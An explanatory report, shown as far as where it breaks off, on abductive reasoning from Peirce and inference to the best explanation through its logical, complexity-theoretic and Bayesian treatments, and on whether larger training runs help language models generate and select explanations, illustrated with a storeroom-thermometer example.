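# Abduction in machine learning and whether larger training runs improve it

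## What abduction is

Abduction is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, gives the simple example of a user who sees a browser error when a web page fails to load. The user supposes that the Wi-Fi is down, because a dead connection would produce such an error. The user may well be wrong, because the error message alone doesn't rule out a crash of the website's server. Trying a second site would help distinguish the two explanations.

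The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) named abduction and classed it as a third kind of inference, alongside deduction and induction. Philosophers have since argued that much of science and medical diagnosis depends on it. More computer scientists began to study it with the rise of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. Developers have improved these models largely by using more computation. It is hard to tell whether this also makes the models better at finding explanations, partly because "abduction" and "more computation" each have more than one meaning.

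### Peirce's schema and the bag of beans

Peirce wrote out the form of the inference in a lecture of 1903, which survives in print as *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. In slightly modernized wording it runs:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

For the browser, C is the error and A is the dead connection. The conclusion is deliberately weak, since Peirce held that abduction asserts its result only as a conjecture. He still counted abduction as logic because it has a definite form. The word "surprising" matters because, as Peirce explained in another lecture of the same year, *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), a phenomenon that meets expectations strengthens old habits of thought and teaches nothing new, while a surprise upsets those habits and creates a need for an idea that connects the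 odd fact to earlier experience. Whether a fact is surprising therefore depends on the background theory, meaning whatever the reasoner already takes to be true. For example, someone who has just unplugged the router expects the error and needs no hypothesis to explain it.

Peirce's *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878) explains abduction with an example. Peirce imagines entering a room that holds several bags of beans. He sees a handful of white beans on the table and, after some searching, finds that one of the bags contains only white beans. The natural guess is that the handful came from that bag. The example involves three statements (a rule, a case and a result), and each kind of inference takes two of them as premises and concludes the third.

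| Inference | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white | Case: this handful came from the bag | Result: this handful is white |
| Induction | Case: this handful came from the bag | Result: this handful is white | Rule: every bean in this bag is white |
| Abduction (which Peirce then called "hypothesis") | Rule: every bean in this bag is white | Result: this handful is white | Case: this handful came from the bag |

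If the premises of the deduction are true, its conclusion has to be true. The induction stretches what someone saw in a sample over the whole bag, and one black bean at the bottom would ruin it. The abduction ends in a claim about where the handful was earlier, which nobody saw, and it fails if the beans came from some other bag or from the kitchen. Peirce's other examples in the same essay make the jump plainer. People find fossils of something like fish far inland and suppose that the sea once covered the land. Collecting more fossils of the same kind would support a generalization about fossils, but the sea is a different sort of thing from anything in the collection. (Philosophers still dispute whether abduction is at bottom a kind of induction.)

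The 1903 schema resembles the bean argument with different labels. Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, matches the surprising fact to the result, the premise "if A, then C" to the rule, and the suspected A to the case. But Peirce later gave the inference a different role. Until roughly the 1890s he treated it as a weak argument, whose premises lend some support to a conclusion. After that he treated it as the first phase of an inquiry. Abduction supplies a hypothesis, deduction works out what else should be observable if the hypothesis holds, and induction tests those predictions. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he explained that he had stopped introducing abduction through the syllogism, and admitted that in one earlier paper he had confused it with a kind of induction.

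Peirce's later account also included instinct, which he had earlier rejected. A physicist who sees an odd result could in principle suspect the positions of the planets, or a mystical word spoken by the dowager empress of China. Peirce estimated that there are trillions of trillions of such possible hypotheses and only one is true, yet the physicist gets close to it within a dozen guesses. According to Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, Peirce explained this by a faculty of guessing, "insight", which both produces hypotheses and keeps the wild ones from coming up. Peirce thought insight was right far more often than chance would allow, though he did not think it was right more often than wrong.

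He based his belief in this faculty on a mixture of evolution, metaphysics and theology, and few people would now accept all of it. But the faculty was meant to solve a real problem, since any reasoner that finds explanations must have some way of considering only a small fraction of the possible ones. In a language model, this selectivity comes from training and from the question it is given, which is one reason to expect that training could matter a good deal.

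### Forming a hypothesis and accepting one

In Peirce's schema, the hypothesis A appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it before drawing the conclusion. Peirce himself remarked that nobody can conjecture A until its whole content is already in that premise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt turned this into an objection in 1958, as Igor Douven recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. Peirce called abduction the only logical operation that introduces new ideas, but the schema introduces none and can at best support an idea that came from somewhere else.

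Frankfurt also rejected a possible defense, that abduction is a filter that picks out which guesses deserve testing. If infinitely many hypotheses would account for a fact, a filter that passes all of them is useless. Douven replies that making a fact "a matter of course" may require explaining it satisfactorily, not merely entailing it, and that only a handful of hypotheses may do so. That seems a fair defense of the filter, but it doesn't explain where the hypothesis A comes from.

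Scholars usually take Peirce's abduction to mean forming hypotheses, but most philosophers today use the word differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Douven distinguishes a historical sense, in which explanatory reasoning helps generate hypotheses, from the modern sense, in which it helps justify them. The modern sense owes most to Gilbert Harman, who named it "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Harman notes that several hypotheses will usually explain the same evidence, so a reasoner must be able to reject the rivals. The reasoner infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other would.

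That is a much stronger conclusion than Peirce's "reason to suspect". It is also explicitly comparative, whereas Peirce's schema can be run with A alone and does not mention a best explanation.

Some scholars think Peirce also described ranking hypotheses by how much they deserve a test. Mohammadian, who thinks Peirce's abduction includes both guessing and this ranking, illustrates the ranking with the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson. In 1964 and 1965 their antenna picked up a faint noise even when they pointed it at dark sky. Possible causes included New York City, the pigeons that had nested in the antenna, and a recent nuclear test. New York was the first to be tested because it was easy to check by turning the antenna toward the city. A hypothesis can be worth testing early even if it is unlikely, so the best order for testing hypotheses may differ from the order of how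 likely they are.

According to Salimi and colleagues, Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, described inference to the best explanation as a two-stage process. The reasoner first produces a limited set of plausible competing hypotheses, then picks the best of them on explanatory grounds. Salimi and colleagues base their own definition of abduction on this and call the stages hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection. This report uses "abduction" to mean both stages together, except where a source is concerned with only one. Hypothesis generation means producing candidate explanations that nobody supplied, and hypothesis selection means judging which of several candidates is best.

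Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, describes a case that shows both stages. In the nineteenth century the physician Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why so many women in his hospital died of childbed fever. He considered district-wide influences, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. Then he noticed that nearly all the sick women were in one of the two maternity wards. That let him discard every candidate that applied equally to both wards. It also suggested a new one, because only in the first ward were women examined by medical students who came straight from autopsies. Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, and the infection hypothesis then explained a second contrast, between the first ward before and after the change. Because the same observation ruled out old hypotheses and prompted a new one, the stages are harder to separate in actual reasoning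 than in a written description.

Lipton also defined "best" more precisely. Scientists sometimes reject every available explanation, so the best one must also be good enough. "Best" could mean either the likeliest explanation or the one that would give the most understanding, which Lipton called the "loveliest". For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing. Lipton argued that inference to the likeliest explanation would be a nearly empty theory, because a theory of inference needs to explain how people judge what is likely. He claimed that they judge it by loveliness. They look for explanatory virtues such as scope, precision, a mechanism and simplicity, and consider a hypothesis with these virtues more likely to be correct. Critics can answer that people are really following probability and that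 the virtues merely correlate with it. Lipton accepted that the more closely the two match, the harder this objection is to rebut.

Even a reasoner that is good at choosing between explanations can only choose from those it has generated. If all of them are wrong, it will pick what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, quoted by Douven, called "the best of a bad lot". Penzias and Wilson's early explanations, which were the city, the pigeons and the bomb test, all failed. They learned of the right one through a casual conversation about other physicists' prediction that the Big Bang should have left faint radiation throughout space.

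This is why it matters which part of abduction a test of a language model covers. A multiple-choice question supplies the candidate explanations, so a model can answer it perfectly without thinking of one. Salimi and colleagues found that researchers use "abductive reasoning" to mean selecting an explanation from a list, writing one from scratch, or filling in missing facts in a formal system. They also found conflicting results. One earlier survey rated abduction the easiest of the three kinds of reasoning for language models, while other researchers found that models struggled with it despite being good at deduction. Both findings could be right because the tasks differ so much.

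### Known explanations and new concepts

Salimi and colleagues describe hypothesis generation as ranging from retrieving a familiar pattern to synthesizing an entirely new theory. A doctor who sees a rash and a fever and thinks of measles is near the familiar end, because the doctor recalls a known disease and fits it to the patient. Philosophers call this selective abduction. In creative abduction, the reasoner introduces a new concept or theory.

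The term "selective abduction" is misleading because it sounds like hypothesis selection. A doctor who thinks of measles unprompted generates a hypothesis by recalling it, whereas a doctor who picks measles from a list of four diseases only selects one.

Plenty of science falls between the extremes. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The theory had succeeded for so long that its being false looked like a poor explanation. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet, and observers soon found Neptune. Adams and Leverrier were proposing a new planet, but they already had the concept of a planet and could use Newton's law to calculate how one would pull on another. Newton's own proposal, that all matter draws other matter in proportion to its quantity, is closer to the creative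 end because it supplied an idea that Adams and Leverrier could later take for granted.

Peirce's bean example is a case of selective abduction. The rule is already known and the bag is in the room, so the reasoner only has to connect the beans to the bag. Peirce's larger claim, that abduction produces new ideas, is about creative abduction, and the bean example doesn't support it.

In the 1903 lecture that contains the schema, Peirce thought that the material of any conclusion must already be present, in pieces, in the premises. If so, even a revolutionary theory is a new arrangement of old parts, and it is no objection to a hypothesis that its parts already existed. Whether an explanation is new also depends on who is forming it. The Big Bang explanation was new to Penzias and Wilson but familiar to the physicists who had made the prediction. A language model has been trained on more text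 than any physicist has read, so it may be able to recall many explanations that a person would have to invent. Success at diagnosis, even impressive success, is therefore weak evidence of the ability to form a new theory.

### How language models are trained, and what "scale" means

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Developers first set these parameters through pretraining. Software splits a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually followed, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred (using natural logarithms). The training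 program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. To make it answer questions and carry out tasks, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and is rewarded for good ones. When an automatic check decides the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For example, the model might try a programming problem many times. A program runs each attempt against a set of tests, and training makes the kinds of output that passed more probable.

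A model's parameters normally stay fixed while someone uses it. The model reads the question, picks a next token according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Many current models reason at length in writing before they answer. A user can also ask for many separate answers to one question and keep the best.

"Scale" can mean three things. The oldest meaning is a bigger pretraining run, with more parameters and more text. Salimi and colleagues' own tests of open models, which range from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, deal mainly with this kind of scale. The second is more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model, with more problems and more attempts at each. The third is more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Drawing a hundred answers instead of one gives an unusual hypothesis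 a hundred chances to turn up, without further training.

Only the first two are larger training runs, but they can interact with the third, since reinforcement learning may teach a model to make good use of longer reasoning. Companies have often increased all three by the time they release a new model, so we can't tell from a better score on a test of abduction alone which increase was responsible, or whether the model would have done as well with the old training and more time to answer.

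## How abduction differs from deduction and induction as a learning problem

Training improves whatever its checks reward, so whether more training could improve abduction depends partly on how an explanation can be checked. Deduction and induction both have good checks, but abduction usually doesn't. A fault in a heated storeroom shows why. The room has three wall thermometers, and one morning all three read 5 degrees above the heater's setting.

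### What there is to check

Suppose a technician knows that a stuck heater makes all three thermometers in the room read high, and assumes that the heater is stuck. It follows that all three will read high. This is deduction, and anyone can check the conclusion step by step. A program can do the checking if the argument is written in a formal language. Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, accepts a proof or reports the step that fails. Developers can use that result as a training signal, and it stays exact however many attempts the model makes.

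Suppose the technician looks through a year of readings and concludes that the third thermometer runs half a degree warmer than the first. This is induction. The technician can test the conclusion by holding back December, finding the pattern in the other eleven months, and checking whether December fits. Nobody has to label anything, because the held-back readings are the right answers. Pretraining works similarly, since the model has to assign probabilities to possible next tokens before it receives the actual one.

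Abduction begins when a technician asks why three thermometers all read high. The heater may be stuck, the thermometers may share a faulty power supply that raises every reading, or each thermometer may have failed separately. All three explanations fit the readings, so the readings alone don't settle which is right. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several incompatible hypotheses fit the same observations.

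Holding back data can eliminate some explanations here, but it can't separate those that predict the same readings. Suppose the technician covers the third thermometer and tries to explain the other two. The hypothesis that only those two are broken predicts a normal third reading, so it fails the test. The stuck heater and the power fault both predict a high reading, so both pass, and more readings from the same wall wouldn't distinguish them. That takes a different kind of observation, such as a reading from a handheld thermometer with its own battery. The technician would usually think to take that reading only with both hypotheses already in mind.

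| | What the reasoner has | What the reasoner seeks | How to check an answer | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Premises | A conclusion that must be true if they are | Go through the proof | Exact, for every attempt |
| Induction | Examples | A rule or prediction for more cases of the same kind | Compare with examples held back | Plentiful, from the data at hand |
| Abduction | An observation and a background theory | Something unobserved that would explain the observation | Check that it fits, then look for new evidence | Sparse and often late: a further test, the known outcome of an old case, or someone's judgment |

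Induction is also underdetermined, since many rules fit any finite set of examples. But if two rules agree on every case a forecaster will ever meet, picking the wrong one doesn't make the forecasts any worse. In abduction, picking the wrong explanation can matter even when both fit the same observations. For example, a technician who mistakes a power fault for a stuck heater replaces the wrong part.

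Earlier AI systems also lacked the background knowledge that abduction requires. According to *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of hypothesis discovery with language models, deduction was the practical thing to study when programmers wrote out a system's knowledge by hand. Standard tests of deduction need fewer than a hundred premises, whereas abduction draws on a vast amount of common knowledge about things like weather, physics and social norms. Few hand-built projects got beyond toy problems. Language models pick up much of this knowledge from text, which removes one obstacle to abduction, but the answers are still difficult to check.

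### Conclusions that new evidence can overturn

Logicians compare forms of inference on three properties. An inference is defeasible if new information can force the reasoner to withdraw its conclusion. It is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion, so that whatever follows from A also follows from A and C together. And it is ampliative if its conclusion goes beyond what the premises already contain. As Salimi and colleagues set them out, deduction is monotonic and neither defeasible nor ampliative, while induction and abduction are both defeasible, non-monotonic and ampliative. (Defeasibility and non-monotonicity are close to being one property, described first informally and then formally.)

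In the storeroom, the deduction from "the heater is stuck" to "all three will read high" stays valid whatever premises are added. A normal reading on the handheld thermometer would cast doubt on the premise about the heater, but not on the validity of the deduction. The same reading might undermine the abduction from the high readings to the stuck heater.

This complicates training, because the right answer to an abductive question depends on the evidence available when someone asks it. If the power supply really was at fault, a developer who labels the three high readings "power fault" teaches the model a guess that those readings may not have favored. Over thousands of similar mornings, the labels would average out to the correct odds. But a scientific anomaly may happen only once, which leaves no other labels to average with its own.

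Because abduction is ampliative, its hypotheses must explain an observation rather than follow from it, and some older language models confused the two. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 216 problems modeled on Peirce's bean example. Each problem gave a rule and an observation, then offered a hypothesis, its negation, and "Neither is a good explanation." In half of the problems "neither" was correct, because one of the other options followed from the premises and explained nothing. For example, if everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy and these cakes were made there, it follows that the cakes are spicy, but that doesn't explain why they were made there. GPT-4 got none of these 108 problems right without worked examples, and Llama-3-70B got 63% right after seeing eight. Both models are now several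 generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### The logical definition

Computer scientists have a standard way to turn abduction into a search problem, and *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) gives a recent version of it. The reasoner has a background theory *T*, an observation *O* and a list of statements that it may assume. It must find a set *H* of statements from the list such that:

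1. *T* and *H* together are consistent, meaning that they can all be true at once.
2. *T* and *H* together entail *O*, meaning that *O* must be true if they are.

Researchers usually prefer a minimal *H*, one that stops being an explanation if the reasoner drops any statement from it.

For the storeroom, *T* contains the rules that a stuck heater or a power fault makes all three thermometers read high, and that a broken thermometer reads high. The list has five possible assumptions: the stuck heater, the power fault and a separate fault for each thermometer. The three minimal explanations are the stuck heater alone, the power fault alone, and the three thermometer faults together. The last is minimal despite its size because dropping any of its faults leaves a high reading unexplained. "The heater is stuck and the first thermometer is broken" also satisfies both conditions but is not minimal,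 because the stuck heater alone explains all three readings. An assumption is "relevant" if some minimal explanation contains it and "necessary" if all of them do. In the technician's problem, every assumption is relevant and none is necessary.

The consistency condition rules out self-contradictory hypotheses, which would otherwise explain any fact because a contradiction entails everything. The list of permitted assumptions prevents an observation from being used as its own explanation. The shorter formula used by He and Chen requires only that the hypothesis entail the observations, so, read literally, it would allow a bare list of the observations to count as a hypothesis about them.

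The definition is exact but narrow. Since the list of assumptions comes with the problem, the reasoner can combine them in new ways but can't introduce a concept that isn't there. Somebody also has to write *T* down, and it contains only what they put in. In He and Chen's example, an English reader may gather from "Sam is a dragon" that Sam is dangerous, and a Chinese reader that Sam brings good fortune, while a formal theory might include only that dragons fly. A language model starts from an unwritten background theory, which gives it far more to work with but makes it much harder to check whether a hypothesis is consistent with that theory.

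### How hard the search is

Even in this simple setting, finding explanations is harder than deduction. Complexity theorists sort problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. The class NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether *n* statements can each be marked true or false in a way that makes a given theory about them true. There are 2ⁿ ways to mark them, but checking one is easy. The class coNP contains the problems for which a "no" answer can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. Deciding whether *T* entails *O* belongs to coNP, because a single case in which *T* is true and *O* is false shows that *T* does not entail *O*.

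Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob worked out in 1995 where abduction belongs, and the survey *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) restates their main results:

- Deciding whether a proposed *H* is an explanation is complete for a class called Dᴾ. It combines an NP question (are *T* and *H* consistent?) with a coNP question (do they entail *O*?).
- Deciding whether any explanation exists is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP. The reasoner has to search through the possible sets *H*, and testing each set already involves hard questions of the kind just described.
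- Deciding whether a given assumption appears in every explanation is complete for Π₂ᴾ, the mirror image of Σ₂ᴾ.

"Complete" means that the problem is in the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, so none of them is harder. If Σ₂ᴾ is larger than NP and coNP, as most theorists believe, deciding whether an explanation exists is strictly harder than deciding what follows from the same theory. Restricting the theory makes the problem easier. For Horn theories, in which a rule can derive only one definite fact from a set of conditions, the problem is in NP.

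These completeness results still hold after an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, because they rest on translations between problems, not on assumptions about running times. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis for more than two decades. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic form of satisfiability, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow also pointed out, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the new algorithm covers satisfiability problems with clauses of a fixed size, not NP problems in general.

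*A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt, 2025) used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and a stronger variant of it to rule out faster algorithms for many restricted kinds of abduction. The refutation of ETH removes the support for those limits. They may still hold, but someone would now have to prove them another way. The paper's own algorithms don't depend on the hypothesis, and they may include the first to beat exhaustive search on a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem. The refutation also won't speed up any practical search for explanations soon. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the refutation's algorithm is itself an exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

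These theoretical results concern exact answers in the worst case, and they show that exhaustive search can't be the general solution. A language model generates a few hypotheses that its training has made probable instead of going through every set of assumptions, so it can be much faster than the theory would suggest but can also miss the right hypothesis.

### The Bayesian definition

The logical definition treats all minimal explanations alike, but a sensible technician would check the heater before concluding that three thermometers broke on the same night. Probability supplies the missing ranking. By Bayes' theorem,

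P(*H* | *O*) ∝ P(*O* | *H*) × P(*H*).

P(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(*O* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the results for all the hypotheses add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the observation. A likelihood can take any value from 0 to 1, so an explanation may make the observation probable without entailing it.

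Suppose the heater is stuck on any given morning with probability 0.01, and a stuck heater produces readings like these 60% of the time. The power fault has a prior of 0.001 and a likelihood of 0.9. Each thermometer has a 0.02 chance of breaking on its own, so the prior for three separate faults is 0.02³, or 0.000008, and their likelihood is 1. The technician then fetches the handheld thermometer, which reads normal. The probability of that reading is 0.02 if the room is too warm, since the handheld would have to be faulty, and 0.98 if the room is at the right temperature.

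| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Likelihood of a normal handheld reading | New posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck heater | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 | 86.9% | 0.02 | 11.9% |
| Shared power fault | 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 | 13.0% | 0.98 | 87.3% |
| Three separate faults | 0.000008 × 1 = 0.000008 | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.8% |

The hypothesis of three separate faults has the highest likelihood but still ranks last. A broken thermometer is twice as common as a stuck heater, but three separate faults at once would be a coincidence, so that hypothesis has a low prior probability. In this example, the preference for explaining several facts by a single cause, a familiar explanatory virtue, follows from the probabilities and needs no separate rule. The handheld reading then reverses the order of the two leading hypotheses, which is a numerical example of non-monotonic reasoning.

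Measuring description length can produce the same ranking. In an efficient code, an event of probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so rarer events get longer descriptions. A message that names a hypothesis and then uses it to describe the observation has a total length of −log₂ P(*H*) − log₂ P(*O* | *H*), which is smallest exactly when P(*O* | *H*) × P(*H*) is largest. For the wall readings, the message takes 7.4 bits with the stuck heater, 10.1 with the power fault and 16.9 with the three separate faults. Adding the handheld reading raises the heater's total to 13.0 bits, because a normal reading is unlikely if the room is hot, but leaves the power fault's total at 10.1.

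This equivalence between the most probable hypothesis and the shortest description underlies the "minimum description length" principle in machine learning. It holds when the code lengths match the probabilities, so choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior. A hypothesis that is short in one language may be long in another, so which hypotheses count as simple depends on the code. The principle also connects explanation with pretraining, because the pretraining penalty of −log *p* per token is a description length (in different units), and a model that predicts text well can therefore compress it well. Some critics deny that compression could ever have produced a theory like general relativity. The equivalence doesn't refute them, because it ranks hypotheses that somebody has already written down.

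### The best of a bad lot

Suppose nobody had thought of the power fault. With only two hypotheses left, the wall readings would make the technician 99.9% sure of the stuck heater. After the normal handheld reading, the figure would still be 93.9%, when it should be 11.9%. The priors, likelihoods and arithmetic are all correct, but the calculation divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list, whether or not the true one is there.

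In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen raised the "bad lot" objection to inference to the best explanation. Ranking hypotheses shows at most that one is better than the others on the list. To conclude that it is true, or even probably true, the reasoner also needs to believe that the truth is likely to be on the list, and the ranking gives no reason to believe that.

Van Fraassen anticipated the reply that people have a knack for thinking of the right candidates, perhaps because evolution gave it to them, and Peirce believed something like this. Evolution might well have made people good at guessing about predators or spoiled food, but it is hard to see why it would have done the same for the structure of atoms. Another reply is that people often have to act, and the best available explanation is then their best guide. That is a reason to send someone to look at the heater, but not to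 be 93.9% sure of what they will find.

Peter Lipton made a stronger reply in 1993. Van Fraassen seems to allow that scientists rank hypotheses reliably. But they rank them using their background theories, and reliable rankings would be a miracle if those theories were mostly false. Scientists chose those theories through earlier rankings, so at least some of the earlier lots must have contained the truth, or something near it. This works fairly well against the idea that all of science might be a series of bad lots. It helps less in a single case like the technician's, where the beliefs about heaters and thermometers were all correct but the list was still missing the right answer.

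Lipton's requirement that the best explanation also be good enough wouldn't have helped at first either, because a stuck heater is a good explanation of three high readings. The normal handheld reading should have raised suspicion, because it had only about a 2% chance if the heater and the separate faults were the only possible explanations. When a new result is improbable under every hypothesis on a list, that is a reason to look for another hypothesis. It doesn't prove that the list is incomplete, since improbable things do happen, and it doesn't show what is missing.

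A Bayesian can try to account for causes missing from the list by adding "something else" to it, but nobody can calculate how likely the readings would be under an unspecified cause. If "something else" has a prior of 0.001 and would produce all four readings 1% of the time, the stuck heater keeps 87% of the probability. Raising that 1% to 90% cuts the heater's share to 12%, so the answer depends almost entirely on a number that the reasoner has to make up.

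The remaining option is to claim only that the best hypothesis is probably nearer the truth than its rivals or, as Peirce did, that there is reason to suspect it is true and to test it. The objection has little force against this modest use of abduction, since testing a wrong hypothesis often shows people that they need a new one.

### Whether abduction is separate from induction

Induction and abduction are alike on all three logical properties, so those properties can't settle whether they are different kinds of inference. Harman thought that induction is a special case of inference to the best explanation. On this view, someone who has seen many white swans is entitled to infer that all swans are white only because that would explain the run of white ones better than, say, a biased sample would. Others treat abduction as a kind of induction. Salimi and colleagues recount that the philosopher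 Paul Thagard, for example, counted any inference that expands knowledge under uncertainty as induction.

Peter Flach and Antonis Kakas, AI researchers who edited a book on the question in 2000, distinguished abduction from induction by what each produces. Abduction uses a background theory to explain particular observations, while induction produces a generalization that also covers unobserved cases. They also thought that a system could use both in a cycle, generalizing from its explanations of single cases. In the same book, the philosopher Stathis Psillos asked whether there are any "absolute, Platonic ideals" of abduction and induction to discover. He treated induction as a kind of abduction and warned that richer philosophical accounts of abduction are harder to turn into programs.

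He and Chen side with Peirce's later view that abduction, deduction and induction are successive phases of an inquiry. They reject Harman's merger because "best" is ambiguous without further assumptions, and because investigators seldom reach a best explanation in one step but keep experimenting and revising. In their example, someone who has seen 99 white swans in Texas then sees a black one in New York. Revising "all swans are white" to "99% of swans are white" is induction, because only the confidence has changed, whereas proposing that a swan's color depends on its habitat is abduction, because it introduces a new idea.

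That division is clear, but most people in machine learning use the terms differently. They would call learning "swans are white" from 99 examples induction, whereas He and Chen count forming the rule as abduction. Papers also classify tests inconsistently. ARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the hidden rule that turns one colored grid into another. *LogiDynamics* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists it among tests of inductive reasoning, while Salimi and colleagues classify a smaller version of it under abduction. One paper could therefore report a higher score on such puzzles as progress in induction, while another reports the same result as progress in abduction.

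If Harman is right, better prediction is some evidence of better abduction, and pretraining directly exercises at least part of that ability. If induction and abduction are separate, a model could become very good at predicting held-out cases without getting better at explaining them.

Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that language models can complete a pattern more reliably when they aren't asked to state its rule. They asked ten models to complete puzzles either directly, which they called induction, or by first stating the hidden pattern and then applying it, which they called abduction followed by deduction. On symbolic matrix puzzles, stating the pattern helped when the models chose from a list of answers, but when they had to write their own, it lowered accuracy from 19% to 11%. They also found that the models were worse at stating a rule than at applying one. The labels are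 the researchers' own, and nobody knows what a network does internally when it answers directly.

For judging a training run, what a problem is called matters less than whether more data of the same kind could expose a wrong answer. In a grid puzzle it could, since a wrong rule will usually fail on another grid. In the storeroom example, more readings from the wall wouldn't help, because a stuck heater and a power fault would produce the same ones.

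## How language models generate candidate explanations

The technician with the hot storeroom could type the three high readings into a language model and ask what caused them. The model would write its answer one token at a time. It would not have to list hypotheses at any step, so a hypothesis would appear in the answer only if the model generated the tokens that express it.

### From a prompt to a hypothesis

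The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens already written:

P(answer | prompt) = P(*t*₁ | prompt) × P(*t*₂ | prompt, *t*₁) × P(*t*₃ | prompt, *t*₁, *t*₂) × …

Many wordings express the same hypothesis, such as "the heater is stuck on" and "the heater won't switch off". The probability that an answer proposes the hypothesis, *p*, is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that do. It is not the posterior probability that the heater is stuck on. The two might be close if people wrote about causes in proportion to how often they occurred, but people write a lot about dramatic faults and seldom about minor causes such as a nudged dial.

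The person running the model can change *p* with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next word is "heater" with probability 0.90, "power" with 0.09 and "sunlight" with 0.01. At a temperature of 2, these become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so unusual causes turn up more often. At 0.5, "heater" gets 99%. A high temperature also makes bad continuations more probable, which limits how much it can help.

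Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, then generate the answer as a continuation of text that includes this working. For example, if the model writes in its working that all three thermometers share a cable, a power fault becomes a more probable answer.

A language model may reproduce a known hypothesis whole, adapt one from a similar case or compose one from familiar parts. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, an essay by Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), includes examples of the first and third. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning gives a stock answer, a weak battery. A model asked why Bob is lying unconscious beside a spilled cup of coffee suggests that he slipped on the coffee, or that he fainted and dropped the cup. Those answers combine ordinary facts about spills, falls and fainting. A model adapts a hypothesis when,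 for example, it applies a fault known from laboratory sensors to a storeroom. The output alone rarely shows which process produced a hypothesis, because a sentence that looks composed may closely match one in the training text.

### Why familiar explanations come first

Pretraining trains a model to give high probability to what people wrote, so common explanations for common events get most of the probability. This helps when a car won't start, because weak batteries are a frequent cause and a good reasoner would also consider them first. It becomes a handicap when the true cause is rare, or when people have seldom connected that cause with the observation.

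Later training can strengthen the preference for the familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that people who compare answers tend to favor the one to which a pretrained model already assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. A model trained on their choices learns to give conventional answers, and collecting more such choices doesn't fix that. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), each successive stage of such training makes a model's outputs less varied. But this narrowing isn't inevitable, since some models in the fine-tuning experiments produced more varied text than the data they were meant to match.

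Different models may also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. If every model had its own distinctive answers, the 50 most similar answers to a request would all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, and that any two answers to the same request will have a lot in common. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and requests such as "write a metaphor about time" are very different from diagnosis. Still, a technician who gets "stuck heater" from five models shouldn't treat that as five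 independent opinions.

### What repeated sampling can do

An obvious way to get past the familiar explanation is to ask many times. If each sample has an independent chance *p* of containing the right explanation, all *k* samples miss it with probability (1−*p*)ᵏ. At least one contains it with probability

1 − (1−*p*)ᵏ.

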